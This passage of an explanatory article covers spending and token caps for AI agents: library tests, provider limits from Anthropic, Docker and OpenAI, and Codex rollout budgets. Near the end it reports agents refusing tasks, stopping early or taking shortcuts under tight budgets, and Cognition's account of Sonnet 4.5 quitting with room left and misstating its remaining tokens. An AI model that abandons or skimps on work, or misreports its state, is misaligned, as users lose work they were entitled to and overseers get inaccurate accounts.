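In a separate test without a cost cap, the agents stopped by themselves before spending $0.0054. Haiku stopped after three steps at 66% of that amount, and GPT-4o mini spent 9%. Khan acknowledges that the library saves nothing on such workloads. The same Haiku model spent 13 times as much with LangGraph's step limit, so the two tests must have differed in more than the cap, and they can't show how much a reservation would save on ordinary work.

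A larger cap of 2 cents let the agents do some work. With Claude Sonnet 4, the five other tools overspent in all 30 runs and Khan's library in none. But in a test with Haiku at the same cap, an ordinary Python counter and the Agent Contracts system also stayed within budget. Like Khan's library, both allowed one call and blocked the next. The important step is checking the budget before the call, which a few lines of code can do.

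Khan also tried the library in Rig, an existing agent framework, with 40 tasks and a cap of 5 cents. The library allowed 22 tasks and refused 18, and the agent spent 4.04 cents. The unspent money would have paid for about five more tasks at the average cost, but the library reserved more than five times the actual cost of each task.

### How providers enforce limits

A session on Anthropic's platform can slightly exceed its cap, as in Avilla's tutorial. According to Anthropic's *Session budgets*, all the agents in a session share one budget, and each can overshoot it by one request. The cap now covers web searches and running time as well as tokens.

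A cap on each session does not limit total spending. When a developer sets up an agent to start sessions automatically, Anthropic applies the cap to every session separately, so 50 sessions capped at $20 each could cost $1,000.

Docker, which makes software for running programs in containers, also lets developers set a budget for an agent. Its sample message reports a run that stopped after spending $0.0312 on a $0.0300 budget. That run cannot resume, whereas an Anthropic session can once the user raises the cap. Pausing is probably better for long tasks, because much of the drop in success under caps in *Done, But Still Working* came from discarding unfinished work.

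OpenAI offers monthly spending limits for a whole organisation or project. A spending alert only sends a notification, while a hard limit makes further requests fail. Spending can still go slightly over a hard limit because OpenAI does not enforce it instantly. Under an earlier system, which users discuss in *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, a monthly budget triggered alerts but never stopped requests.

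Customers can easily mistake one kind of limit for the other. In the forum thread *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, a customer reports that a project spent $1,800 under a $1,000 cap and suspects a fault. Another user replies that there had been no working hard limits for about a year, but the customer disputes this. It is unclear from the thread who was right, or whether agents did the spending.

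### Which products tell the model its limit

Some products show the model its limit, some only enforce it, and OpenAI's Codex can do both:

| Product | What the model is told | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic session budget | Nothing automatically | The session pauses |
| Anthropic task budget | A running countdown of tokens | The model should finish, but may go over |
| Context awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | Space left in the context window, after every tool call | The model can write no more |
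| Codex rollout budget | Reminders as the budget runs down | The run stops after requests in progress finish |

Anthropic's hosted agents support session budgets but not task budgets, so a developer who wants both a countdown and a cap on the whole run has to build part of the system.

Anthropic advises developers to measure how many tokens their tasks use without a budget, then set the initial budget at the 99th percentile of that usage. Only about one run in a hundred would have needed more, so in most runs the countdown gives the agent little reason to economise. Developers can then test lower budgets, down to the minimum of 20,000 tokens.

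An agent may do less work if its budget is too small. In June 2026, Anthropic warned that a model given 20,000 tokens for several hours of coding might refuse the task, do only a small part of it or stop early. A model can also stop earlier than necessary because of an accounting error. If a developer's code subtracts the tokens already used from the budget but also resends the full history, the model's budget countdown falls too fast.

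The Codex feature is off by default. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Rollout Token Budgets* that it reminds the model each time another tenth of the budget is used, unless the developer chooses other thresholds. The developer can also make input tokens count for less than output tokens, which matters because an agent resends its history on every turn. In the earlier example, where each turn adds 2,000 tokens, a budget of 200,000 tokens would run out on the fourteenth turn if input counted in full. If input counted at a tenth, all 20 turns would use 42,000, ignoring output. According to Vaughan's *Rollout Token Budgets in Codex CLI* (2026), agents working together share one budget, and each can finish its current response after the budget runs out.

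Codex also has a mode that keeps the agent working until it reaches a goal. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* lists a budget limit among the conditions that end such a run. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, notes that Codex adds prompts at the end of a turn. One is named "budget_limit", which suggests that the model is notified when it has reached its limit.

### Finishing early under a perceived limit

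A model can also stop too soon because it predicts that it will run out of context. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports this behaviour in the company's coding agent, Devin. The model summarised its progress and hurried to finish as its context window filled up. It sometimes took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete even when it had plenty of room. Cognition called this "context anxiety".

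Instructions at the start of the conversation did not solve the problem, so Cognition repeated them at the end of the prompt. Enabling a million-token context window but using only 200,000 tokens worked better. The model then behaved normally, apparently because it no longer predicted that it would run out of context.

Cognition also found that Sonnet 4.5 consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and gave precise but wrong figures. This is surprising, because Anthropic sends the model a count of its remaining tokens after every tool call. Cognition does not explain the discrepancy.

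The report comes from people who worked closely with the model, but it gives no figures for how often Devin stopped early and describes no controlled comparison. It is also about running out of context window space, and a model may behave differently when it is running out of money. Still, it is the clearest account of a deployed agent doing worse because of a limit it had not reached.

Anthropic sends these automatic updates only to Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, so developers who want a newer model to track a budget have to set one themselves.
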